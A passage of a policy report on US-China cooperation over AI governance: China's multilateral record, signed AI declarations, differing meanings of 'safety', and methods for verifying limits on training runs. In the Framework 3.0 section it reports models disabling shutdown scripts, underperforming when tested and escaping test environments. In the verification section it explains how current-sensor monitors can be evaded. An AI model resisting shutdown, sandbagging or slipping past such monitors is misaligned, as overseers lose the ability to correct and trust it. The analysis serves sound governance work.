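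China's argument had some merit, since the group exists to stop nuclear trade from helping countries build bombs. But China is also an ally of Pakistan, which applied a week after India. Eight years earlier, under heavy American pressure, China had let through an exemption that allowed members to sell India civilian nuclear technology. It still refused to admit India as a member, which would have given India a veto over Pakistan's application.

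China doesn't need a veto to keep Taiwan out of UN bodies, because most members usually side with China on the question. In 2004, the WHO's members voted 133 to 25 against letting Taiwan observe the World Health Assembly, the organization's annual meeting, with the United States in the minority. Taiwan did attend as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when its government was on good terms with Beijing, but the invitations stopped after Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing distrusted, became president. ICAO, the UN's aviation body, likewise invited Taiwan as a guest to its 2013 assembly but not to its 2016 assembly.

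An AI agency would run into this problem quickly, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. An agency that tracked chips without talking to Taiwanese officials would miss the start of the supply chain. Majority voting would not help if most members sided with Beijing. A workable answer is to copy the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan in January 2002, three weeks after China, as a "separate customs territory" rather than a state. The founders would be wise to put similar wording in the charter, since Beijing would probably make it harder to add later.

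China has also tried to get its own designs adopted. In September 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners presented "New IP" to the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). New IP would have replaced the basic protocol that carries data across the internet. Huawei argued that future uses such as remote surgery needed more reliable connections. Critics feared that the design would give governments and network operators more control over users.

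A Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, headed the ITU at the time, so China seemed to have a good opportunity to capture it, but the plan failed. The engineers who maintain the existing protocols replied that they saw no need to replace them, Western governments objected, and New IP had not become a standard when the ITU held its standards assembly in March 2022. Other countries were able to block the plan through consensus, as China had done with Antarctic reserves. Parts of New IP have since come back under other names.

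### Ozone and trade

China did not sign the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It joined in 1991, after rich countries had agreed to a fund that would pay for developing countries to switch to substitutes. China has since received more than $1 billion from the fund. In 2007 it stopped most production of CFCs, the main chemicals involved, more than two years ahead of its deadline.

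China's compliance later slipped on one banned chemical, CFC-11. In 2019 a team of atmospheric scientists traced roughly half of an unexpected rise in emissions of it to eastern China. The government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. In 2021 China accepted the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cuts the use of HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States ratified it a year later. But China's schedule is easier than that of the rich countries, with a freeze in 2024 and the deepest cuts in the 2040s.

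China has shown a similar willingness to obey trade rulings, with some reluctance. After losing a case over its limits on rare earth exports in 2014, it removed the quotas and export taxes within a year. After losing one over electronic payments in 2012, it changed its rules, but American Express did not get a license to process local card payments until 2020. Timothy Webster, a law professor, called such conduct "paper compliance", in which China amends the offending law but the foreign company benefits less than it expected.

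The most damaging obstruction in the WTO has come from the United States. The organization appoints its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States has blocked new appointments since 2017. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A country that loses a case can still file one, which leaves the ruling unresolved. China, the EU and other members set up a substitute system for appeals among themselves.

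### When China invests, holds out or free-rides

In *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2019), Scott Kastner, Margaret Pearson and Chad Rector attribute this mixture largely to how well China would do without an agreement, compared with the established powers. If failure would hurt China more, it tends to invest in making the arrangement work. If failure would hurt China less, it can hold out for concessions when the other powers think they need its participation, or free-ride when they don't, taking the benefits while others do the work.

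The theory fits several of the cases above. The ozone treaty would have achieved little without a country of China's size, and China held out until the rich countries agreed to pay. In Antarctica, where every member must agree to a decision, China loses very little if no new reserves are created. China needed its export markets and invested in the WTO.

Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard argues in *China in a World of Orders* (2019) that the world has several orders rather than one, with separate rules for trade, arms, the environment, political rights and other issues, and that China's support varies among them. It strongly supports the rules that protect sovereignty, mostly accepts those on trade, and resists those on political freedoms and the free flow of information. An AI agency would involve several of these areas, so China's average record across the UN is a poor guide to how it would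 behave in such an agency.

Applied to AI, the two accounts together suggest different behavior for each function:

- Limits on development. The United States won't accept them unless China does, and China can tolerate failure while it is catching up. It should hold out, most likely for an end to chip export controls.
- Inspection. The same bargaining power applies, with objections on grounds of sovereignty added. This is where dilution seems most likely.
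- Incident notification. A misread accident would hurt both countries badly, and neither can prevent it alone, so China has reason to invest.
- Scientific assessment and standards. Others can do much of the work without China. It may free-ride, or join cheaply and press for more attention to development.

This prediction comes from a theory built on other subjects, and a severe accident in China could prove it wrong. If it holds, the more strongly supporters of including China from the start insist that nothing will work without it, the more concessions China can demand for joining. That favors the allies-first option, because its founders could turn down a bad offer.

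### Who signed what on AI

China's record on AI itself is short and mostly cooperative. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries acquire AI skills, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither text covers military uses.

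The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*), acting by consensus (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Consensus broke down in February 2026, when the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and asked for a recorded vote on its 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Only Paraguay joined the United States, while China and most American allies voted in favor, Newsday reported. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", as one would expect from a government that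 puts development first.

Governments choose whether to sign the declarations made at AI summits, and China has signed some but not all of them. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the EU in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul the following May but didn't sign their statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed, while the United States and Britain refused. China, the United States and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US, Russia, China among over 80 nations* (2026).

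That declaration shows that a longer list of signatories can mean a weaker text. The wording, printed in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026), supports industry-led voluntary measures on security and takes note of several schemes that it labels voluntary. It is much milder than the Bletchley Declaration. China can't be the sole cause, because it had signed the stronger text too.

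Military AI has divided the United States and China more. Reports from the first summit on the subject, in The Hague in February 2023, list both among the signatories of a call to action, though *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, in The Straits Times, omits China from its recap of that summit. China did not join the next document, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country joined the one in A Coruña in February 2026, which only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

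The table lists these texts alongside two UN votes and the latest talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports the 2023 vote, and its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports the 2025 vote.

| Date | Text or vote | China | United States |
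|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Military AI, The Hague | Signed | Signed |
| Nov 2023 | UN committee, autonomous weapons (164–5, 8 abstentions) | Abstained | For |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI | Co-sponsored | Led |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement | Did not sign | Signed |
| Jul 2024 | UN resolution on AI skills | Led | Co-sponsored |
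| Sep 2024 | Military AI, Seoul | Did not sign | Signed |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | Signed | Refused |
| Aug 2025 | UN panel and dialogue | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on military AI (167–5, 5 abstentions) | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| Feb 2026 | Military AI, A Coruña | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Feb 2026 | UN panel's members (117–2, 2 abstentions) | For | Against |
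| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Nov 2026 | Protocol on autonomous weapons | Open to one | Hesitated over binding rules |

China held back four times, three of them before 2025, while the United States held back five times, all since Trump returned to office. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in 2025 after voting for a similar one in 2024. The United States explained that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". In the same session, states voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, so China was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that did not.

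The talks on autonomous weapons are an example of an agreement being diluted during negotiation. They take place under a weapons convention with 128 parties, any of which can block a decision. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee in favour of negotiating an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). On 21 November, the convention's members agreed only to "elaborate" one by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. The consensus rule made a weak agreement likely, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

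Russia did most of the blocking. Its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). China, like Iran and many European states, supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which cites an account in The Guardian. China may give up little by taking this position. Its 2022 paper for these talks proposed banning only weapons that have every feature on a list, including that nobody can switch them off once they start, and few armies would want such a weapon.

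The same doubt applies to every entry in the table. None of these texts obliges China to admit an inspector or stop a training run, so China gave up little by signing them. The signatures are still evidence against the idea that Beijing habitually obstructs AI governance. If a charter conference met today, the American delegation would be more likely to want a strictness of 3.

### Charter rules that limit blocking

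The founders could start by requiring unanimity for only a few decisions and using majorities for the rest. The Montreal Protocol is a useful example. When its members tighten the schedule for a chemical already in the treaty, they first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can make a decision that binds everyone, as long as it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. They have always agreed without a vote, perhaps partly because a member that refuses knows it could be outvoted.

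An AI agency could similarly require a majority of all members and a majority of those with advanced AI industries. If the second group contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is two. If it also included chipmaking countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, China could not block a decision alone, but it would complain, with reason, that the group was full of American allies. China and the United States would probably both insist on a veto over new limits on AI training. Majority voting might then cover test methods, reporting deadlines, the budget and staff, which would still keep the agency running during a dispute.

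Some decisions should take effect unless members stop them. In the WTO, a first-level ruling stands unless the loser appeals or every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China and the United States both ratified in 1997, applies the idea to inspections. If one member asks for a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member has asked for one, so the rule is untested, but China has accepted it on paper. Appointments need the same protection, as the WTO's empty appeals court shows. An inspector or judge could stay in office until the members agree on a successor.

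Rules should also remain in force while members argue about changing them. China may ask for an expiry date in return for signing, as it did in the negotiations over the Ross Sea marine protected area. The founders could instead offer a review after ten years, with the limits continuing unless two-thirds vote to end them.

These rules can stop a member from blocking a decision but not from ignoring it. The Soviet Union, for example, delayed the IAEA's inspections for years without a veto. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so countries that stayed out would lose customers. O'Keefe's plan to cut rule-breakers off from chips would work similarly. Leaving would then hurt China as long as it needs foreign chips, but it would hurt the United States only if US allies were willing to shut out American companies.

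## What the two governments mean by AI safety

An agency's members can settle by vote how strict a test for dangerous models should be, but only if they already agree that testing such models is the agency's job. Beijing and Washington both say they want AI to be safe. Both count among the dangers criminals who use AI to make weapons or attack computers, and AI agents that escape their operators' control. They disagree about political content and access to chips.

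### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". On its title page, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates the word as "Safety" in the title and as "security" in "Cybersecurity", which is part of the name of TC260, the national committee that drafts China's standards in this field. Both words also appear in a foreign ministry statement quoted in PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), in which China gives equal weight to development and "security" and promises AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable".

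The difficulty with *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", comes from how the Chinese government uses it. Xi's national security doctrine, which dates from 2014, treats political security, meaning above all the Communist Party's hold on power, as the foundation of every other kind. A model therefore fails at *anquan* if it explains how to make a pathogen, and also if it questions the Party's right to rule. The double meaning itself needn't confuse anyone, since German *Sicherheit* has it too and Chinese researchers have separate terms for loss of control and for alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend).

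If the agency's charter required members to report every "serious AI safety incident", and the English and Chinese texts were equally valid, a Chinese official could report an American chatbot for describing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The Americans would call the description free speech. The drafters could avoid this dispute by listing the events members must report, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission, and using the word "safety" only in the preamble.

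Even a list needs terms that outsiders can check. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that in 2015 both governments agreed not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their companies. The agreement did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

"Human control" is also ambiguous. Xi called for it at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and Chatham House argues that in China the phrase effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. The ambiguity matters little if an AI agent is attacking a power grid, since both governments want somebody to be able to turn it off. But a surveillance system that does exactly what the police ask would count as controlled in Beijing, however many people it harmed.

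### The argument over "super intelligence"

An English term has also caused trouble. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that the White House uses "super intelligence" (SI) in the names of both the dialogue and the incident channel agreed in September, while the Chinese text uses only "AI".

Washington evidently uses "superintelligence" more broadly than the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability, because VOA, the US government's broadcaster, applies "SI" to the models that Moonshot already sells. A channel limited to the usual sense would not cover agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. But the two names probably refer to the same systems, so the dispute needn't delay an incident line. It would matter in a treaty that banned superintelligence, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does, because under Washington's usage the ban could cover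 products already on the market.

### What China's frameworks list

TC260 has published a framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), was meant to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. It divided risks into those in the technology itself, such as biased data or models that nobody can explain, and those that arise when people use it, such as cyberattacks and fraud. It described loss of control as a distant possibility, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from humans.

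SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the 2025 version gave more attention to social effects, including job losses, and introduced a way of grading risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Leading laboratories and universities helped draft the framework, as did Alibaba and Huawei, so it is a fair guide to what Chinese specialists can agree on.

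By 2026, there were reports of what had once been a distant possibility. Framework 3.0 describes events and risks that American safety researchers would recognize. It says that models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI that improves itself may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

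Some parts of China's AI safety framework would surprise American readers. It calls innovation the first priority and lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI's supply chain. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, it includes all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, along with threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the gap between countries with and without advanced AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI adds respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

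Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published a narrower framework for frontier models in 2025. It has four categories of risk (misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic effects) and two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that developers must not accept, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching it. The laboratory then tested models in seven areas:

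- hacking
- biological and chemical dangers
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research without human control
- self-replication
- collusion between models

This list is close to what a leading American developer would test, and it does not include political content. It would be a better starting point for a joint test plan by engineers from the two countries than TC260's framework.

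The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, would be the obvious Chinese partner for that work. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. But its main function in mid-2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, was to represent China abroad, whereas Britain's institute tests models itself.

### What Chinese developers must do

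None of these frameworks is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that Framework 3.0 is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 陈, 2026). Ignoring it may therefore hurt a company even though it breaks no rule.

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Providers must keep their output in line with "core socialist values", and some must pass a security assessment before launch. The measures also let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But the duties apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. They would not obviously cover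 a Chinese laboratory that used an unreleased model to run an exercise like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

A mandatory Chinese standard on labeling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out basic requirements for generative AI. It is formally only recommended, but companies follow it when they apply for approval. Its list of 31 risks begins with content that incites people to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights, but does not include a model resisting shutdown.

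Chinese law is strictest about content and has only begun to deal with loss of control over AI. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. Official guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

Agents may be the first exception. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that in May 2026 three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, believes would be the first in the world.

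### What the United States has instead

American policy on frontier risks consists mostly of voluntary commitments. The best-known federal text, the AI Risk Management Framework, calls for organizations to define who oversees an AI system and suggests that people should be able to shut it down. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that companies are free to ignore the framework.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center was to focus on standards and demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. Like China, the United States had tied AI safety to national security, but the two governments defined the threat differently.

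The developers' own frameworks are more detailed. Google's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, these levels cover hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing its models for manipulation before release. American developers therefore disagree about a risk that the Shanghai laboratory considers a frontier risk.

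On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. The strictest binding rules come from California, where a 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from causes that include a model evading its developer's control. In November the state's advisers proposed independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

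Neither country has a national law that stops companies from training models that people might lose control of. China's binding national rules on AI mainly cover content and public services, while the US federal government relies on companies to keep their promises.

### The two lists side by side

| Danger | China | United States | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | In the TC260 and Shanghai frameworks | In developers' frameworks and CAISI's work | Overlap |
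| Cyber misuse | Listed, with added fear of American models | Listed, with added fear of Chinese models | Overlap on criminals, conflict on spying |
| Loss of control | Listed since 2024, first agent rules in 2026 | In developers' frameworks and California law | Overlap on the danger, partial on the remedy |
| Military use | Outside WAICO, spoken promise in Shenzhen | Outside developers' frameworks, same promise | Partial overlap |
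| Content | Binding rules, political content first | No general federal rule | Conflict |
| Jobs | Listed as a social risk | Mostly left to economic policy | Partial overlap |
| Access for developing countries | A central aim, with export controls listed as a risk | Export controls seen as protection | Conflict |

China and the United States both fear cyberattacks that use AI, but each sees the other as a threat. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, Outlook India reports. American officials fear Chinese hackers with similar tools. Both governments want to keep such models from criminals, but neither has offered to stop its own intelligence services from using them.

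Agreement in principle on biological misuse has not produced equal safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that experts in both countries share a general understanding of harmful uses and countermeasures. They also cite a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models. An agency could usefully work on that gap without first defining safety.

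Better translation can't settle the two governments' disagreement over content. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Chinese law requires some of what CAISI recorded as a defect. If an agency had to rate models for "safety" in general, the two governments would want opposite scores on the same answers. It would be wiser to keep political content out of the agency's charter. Beijing could probably accept this, because it would keep its control over content at home.

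Access to chips and models would be harder to leave off the agency's agenda. China has promised development to its partners in WAICO, and they would ask what they had gained from an agency that only policed dangers. The founders could offer training and free safety tools, but Beijing will probably bring up export controls even if they are not on the agenda.

### Liu Chong's proposal

A Chinese scholar has suggested starting with the vocabulary itself. Liu Chong directs a technology research center at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. According to 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, which draws on a South China Morning Post report of 30 September, Liu wants governments, companies and researchers in both countries to agree on three things:

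- how much independent action makes an AI system dangerous
- which kinds of behavior count as a security incident
- when the risk is high enough to slow or stop training

The two countries would not need to share technology or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu also doubts that anyone can draw fixed red lines while the technology changes so fast. He proposes a response that becomes stricter as the danger grows.

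An agent that ignored an instruction in a laboratory might lead only to a written report. If it reached an outside system, its developer would have to warn the other government. If it then resisted shutdown, the developer would suspend it. Repeated cases in more capable models could lead to a pause in training. Engineers could revise these responses each year without reopening a treaty.

The weakness of a graded scale is that a government can always argue that an incident belongs one step lower. A red line leaves less to argue about, which is partly why the Western and Chinese scientists who met in Venice favored red lines. The Shanghai framework suggests a compromise, with yellow lines that engineers can move and a few red ones that they can't.

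Liu's list covers most of the same work as an American one, but the two proposals differ on who should do it. In September OpenAI proposed common measures of progress toward AI that improves itself, conditions that would trigger an immediate human review, and shared rules for classifying incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). It wanted to develop them through the network of AI institutes, and the ten countries it named as having an institute did not include China.

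Liu's third item is the most interesting, because Beijing has dismissed American calls to slow down, including Amodei's. Trump's adviser David Sacks told Fox News that China had "already rejected" the idea, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). SCSP reports that Trump said before the summit that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Beijing could still accept a pause triggered by a dangerous event, because it would apply to whichever company caused the event, whereas a general slowdown would leave China behind. Liu doesn't speak for the government, but a think tank so close to the security services is unlikely to have raised the subject carelessly.

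### Real policy or diplomacy

An American negotiator might suspect that Chinese officials talk about loss of control mainly to gain standing abroad, relief from chip controls, or a reason for American companies to slow down. There is some evidence for this. The safety association's main job was diplomatic, and *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, wants outsiders to judge Beijing by what it does, and points out that China trails the United States on safeguards for open models despite all its regulation.

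Framework 3.0 appeared ten days before Xi reached the White House, but that may not mean Beijing wrote it for Trump. The earlier versions appeared on 9 September 2024 and 15 September 2025, when no summit was near.

Much of the Chinese work is also aimed at a domestic audience, which suggests that the government cares about more than its image abroad. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to the benchmark it uses to test models, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, new limits on hacking in Kimi and a safety department at ByteDance. Fangcun AI, a private Chinese company, tested DeepSeek's latest model and reported that it sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the rules. The state-run Global Times publicized the result in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun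 urges greater attention to AI safety*.

China may have other motives too. Schaefer, the Trivium analyst, explains China's tighter rules and its willingness to slow model releases as part of a decade-long contest over whose technology and rules the developing world adopts. On this view, a careful release would protect a Chinese brand's reputation as well as the public.

To tell the two readings apart, one needs evidence that is much more likely under one than the other. In odds form,

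new odds = old odds × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if diplomacy)

A summit speech about human control is about equally likely either way, so it changes nothing. Suppose instead that a regulator delays a popular Chinese model for months because it resisted shutdown. If that had a 40 percent chance of happening within two years under real concern and 5 percent under mere diplomacy, it would multiply the odds by eight and turn an even guess into 89 percent. If it didn't happen, the even guess would fall only to about 39 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

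A few other developments would be nearly as informative:

- The mandatory agent standard takes effect with tests that a model can fail, and a large company fails one.
- Rules cover models that companies use only in-house.
- Beijing tells other governments about a Chinese accident that they would not otherwise have discovered.
- The safety association or a state laboratory gets access to models before release and can publish bad results.

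On present evidence, China's concern about AI agents that break into computers seems real, because its regulators have begun to impose duties on developers and would have reason to do so even without foreign scrutiny. Its concern about superintelligence is much less certain, because no Chinese company has yet had to give anything up because of it.

A Chinese negotiator could apply the same test to Washington. The administration took up AI safety with Beijing only after Mythos, its accord with the companies is unenforceable, and Trump has called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". The administration's temporary limits on frontier models in 2026 do count under this test because they involved a sacrifice, but some of them were export controls, which to Beijing look more like rivalry than safety.

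## Verification that both governments could accept

A government that limits its own AI companies will want to know whether its rival is doing the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that an agreement's political chances can depend on whether states can tell who is complying. Neither Washington nor Beijing will let the other examine its companies' models or move freely through its data centers, so each needs a way to check the other's compliance without that access. If that can't be done, China and the other founders will have little reason to rely on each other's commitments under the charter.

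### What inspectors would have to confirm

Suppose the agency bans training runs above 10^26 operations unless the developer has passed certain tests. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared runs follow the rule and that nobody is carrying out an undeclared run above the limit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to cheat. A developer could lie about a declared run, or describe it honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rule. It could also hide a run in a data center that inspectors know about, or in one they don't know about. A system of checks is about as effective as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the easiest of these options.

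Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out the first full scheme. It has three parts:

- At random moments, each AI chip saves a copy of the piece of the model in its memory, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy.
- The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
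- Governments keep a directory of who owns every chip. Inspectors pick chips from it at random and compare their records with the transcripts.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If the run used 1 percent of a country's chips, the chance of missing it after n random inspections is 0.99^n, so 230 inspections would catch it about 90 percent of the time. The table applies Shavit's fuller formula to ten million Nvidia H100s. This formula also accounts for chips that haven't yet saved a record. The table assumes a month-long run, a 90 percent chance of catching it within 30 days of its end, and inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year.

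| Limit on a training run | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (as in China's draft export controls) | About 7,600 | 8 |
| 10^25 (the EU's threshold) | About 76,000 | 76 |
| 10^24 (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty) | About 760,000 | 760 |

The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has some 20 million frontier AI chips, which would double every figure, and faster chips would raise them further. Shavit's guarantee also applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. Even so, a handful of people could police a limit of 10^26 if every chip kept accurate records and the directory were complete, though neither condition is met today.

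### Six methods, from the least intrusive to the most

| Method | What it detects | What it reveals | Whose hardware one must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | Large sites | Location and size | One's own, plus the other side's grid data | In use |
| Chip registry | Missing chips | Each owner's computing power | Serial numbers on the other side's chips | Partial, from sales records |
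| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, machines that should be off | Layout and equipment | Jointly checked seals and cameras | Possible once the host agrees |
| Sensors and network devices | Undeclared work at a known site | Patterns of use, hashes of traffic | Devices that both sides have examined | Laboratory tests and designs |
| Functions inside chips | What each chip computed | Possibly everything it processed | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but not secure enough |
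| Protected re-running | False accounts of a run | Weights and data, to a sealed computer | The computer that repeats the work | Early pilots |

Governments can use satellites to look for data centers without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations, but only three days for one of 10^24. Satellites are therefore a fair check on the highest limit but almost useless for the lowest. To avoid detection, a developer could also split a run among several small sites or put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

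A chip registry would start at the factories. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through a few companies, so governments could count them there and follow each one to its owner. Chips already sold would be harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million or so to smaller companies and unknown owners. Smuggled chips are a serious gap. The middle estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips. If all of them were H100s and somebody gathered them in one place, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

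Inspectors who enter a data center can count its chips, look for hidden rooms and install cameras. By looking at a rack, they can tell whether it is switched off, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. If a government won't admit inspectors, Shavit suggests removing the storage from a sample of chips and sending the chips to a neutral site.

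Inspectors could also check the cables that connect AI chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly, but they can run a finished model over much slower connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses limits on the speed of these connections. Checking this limit would reveal nothing about the model, though a cheater might still train one slowly.

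The most encouraging recent test used a current sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current during permitted work and had software flag anything that didn't match. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when the operator used one of five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a typical delay of three seconds.

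That is a good result for one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth the size of Kimi K3. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings. Kimpson also found that an operator who slipped 90 seconds of training into the recording used to set the alarm could then hide one kind of training completely, and the monitor would give no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control that recording session.

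Other devices would monitor the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a box that computes hashes of all the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a protected facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

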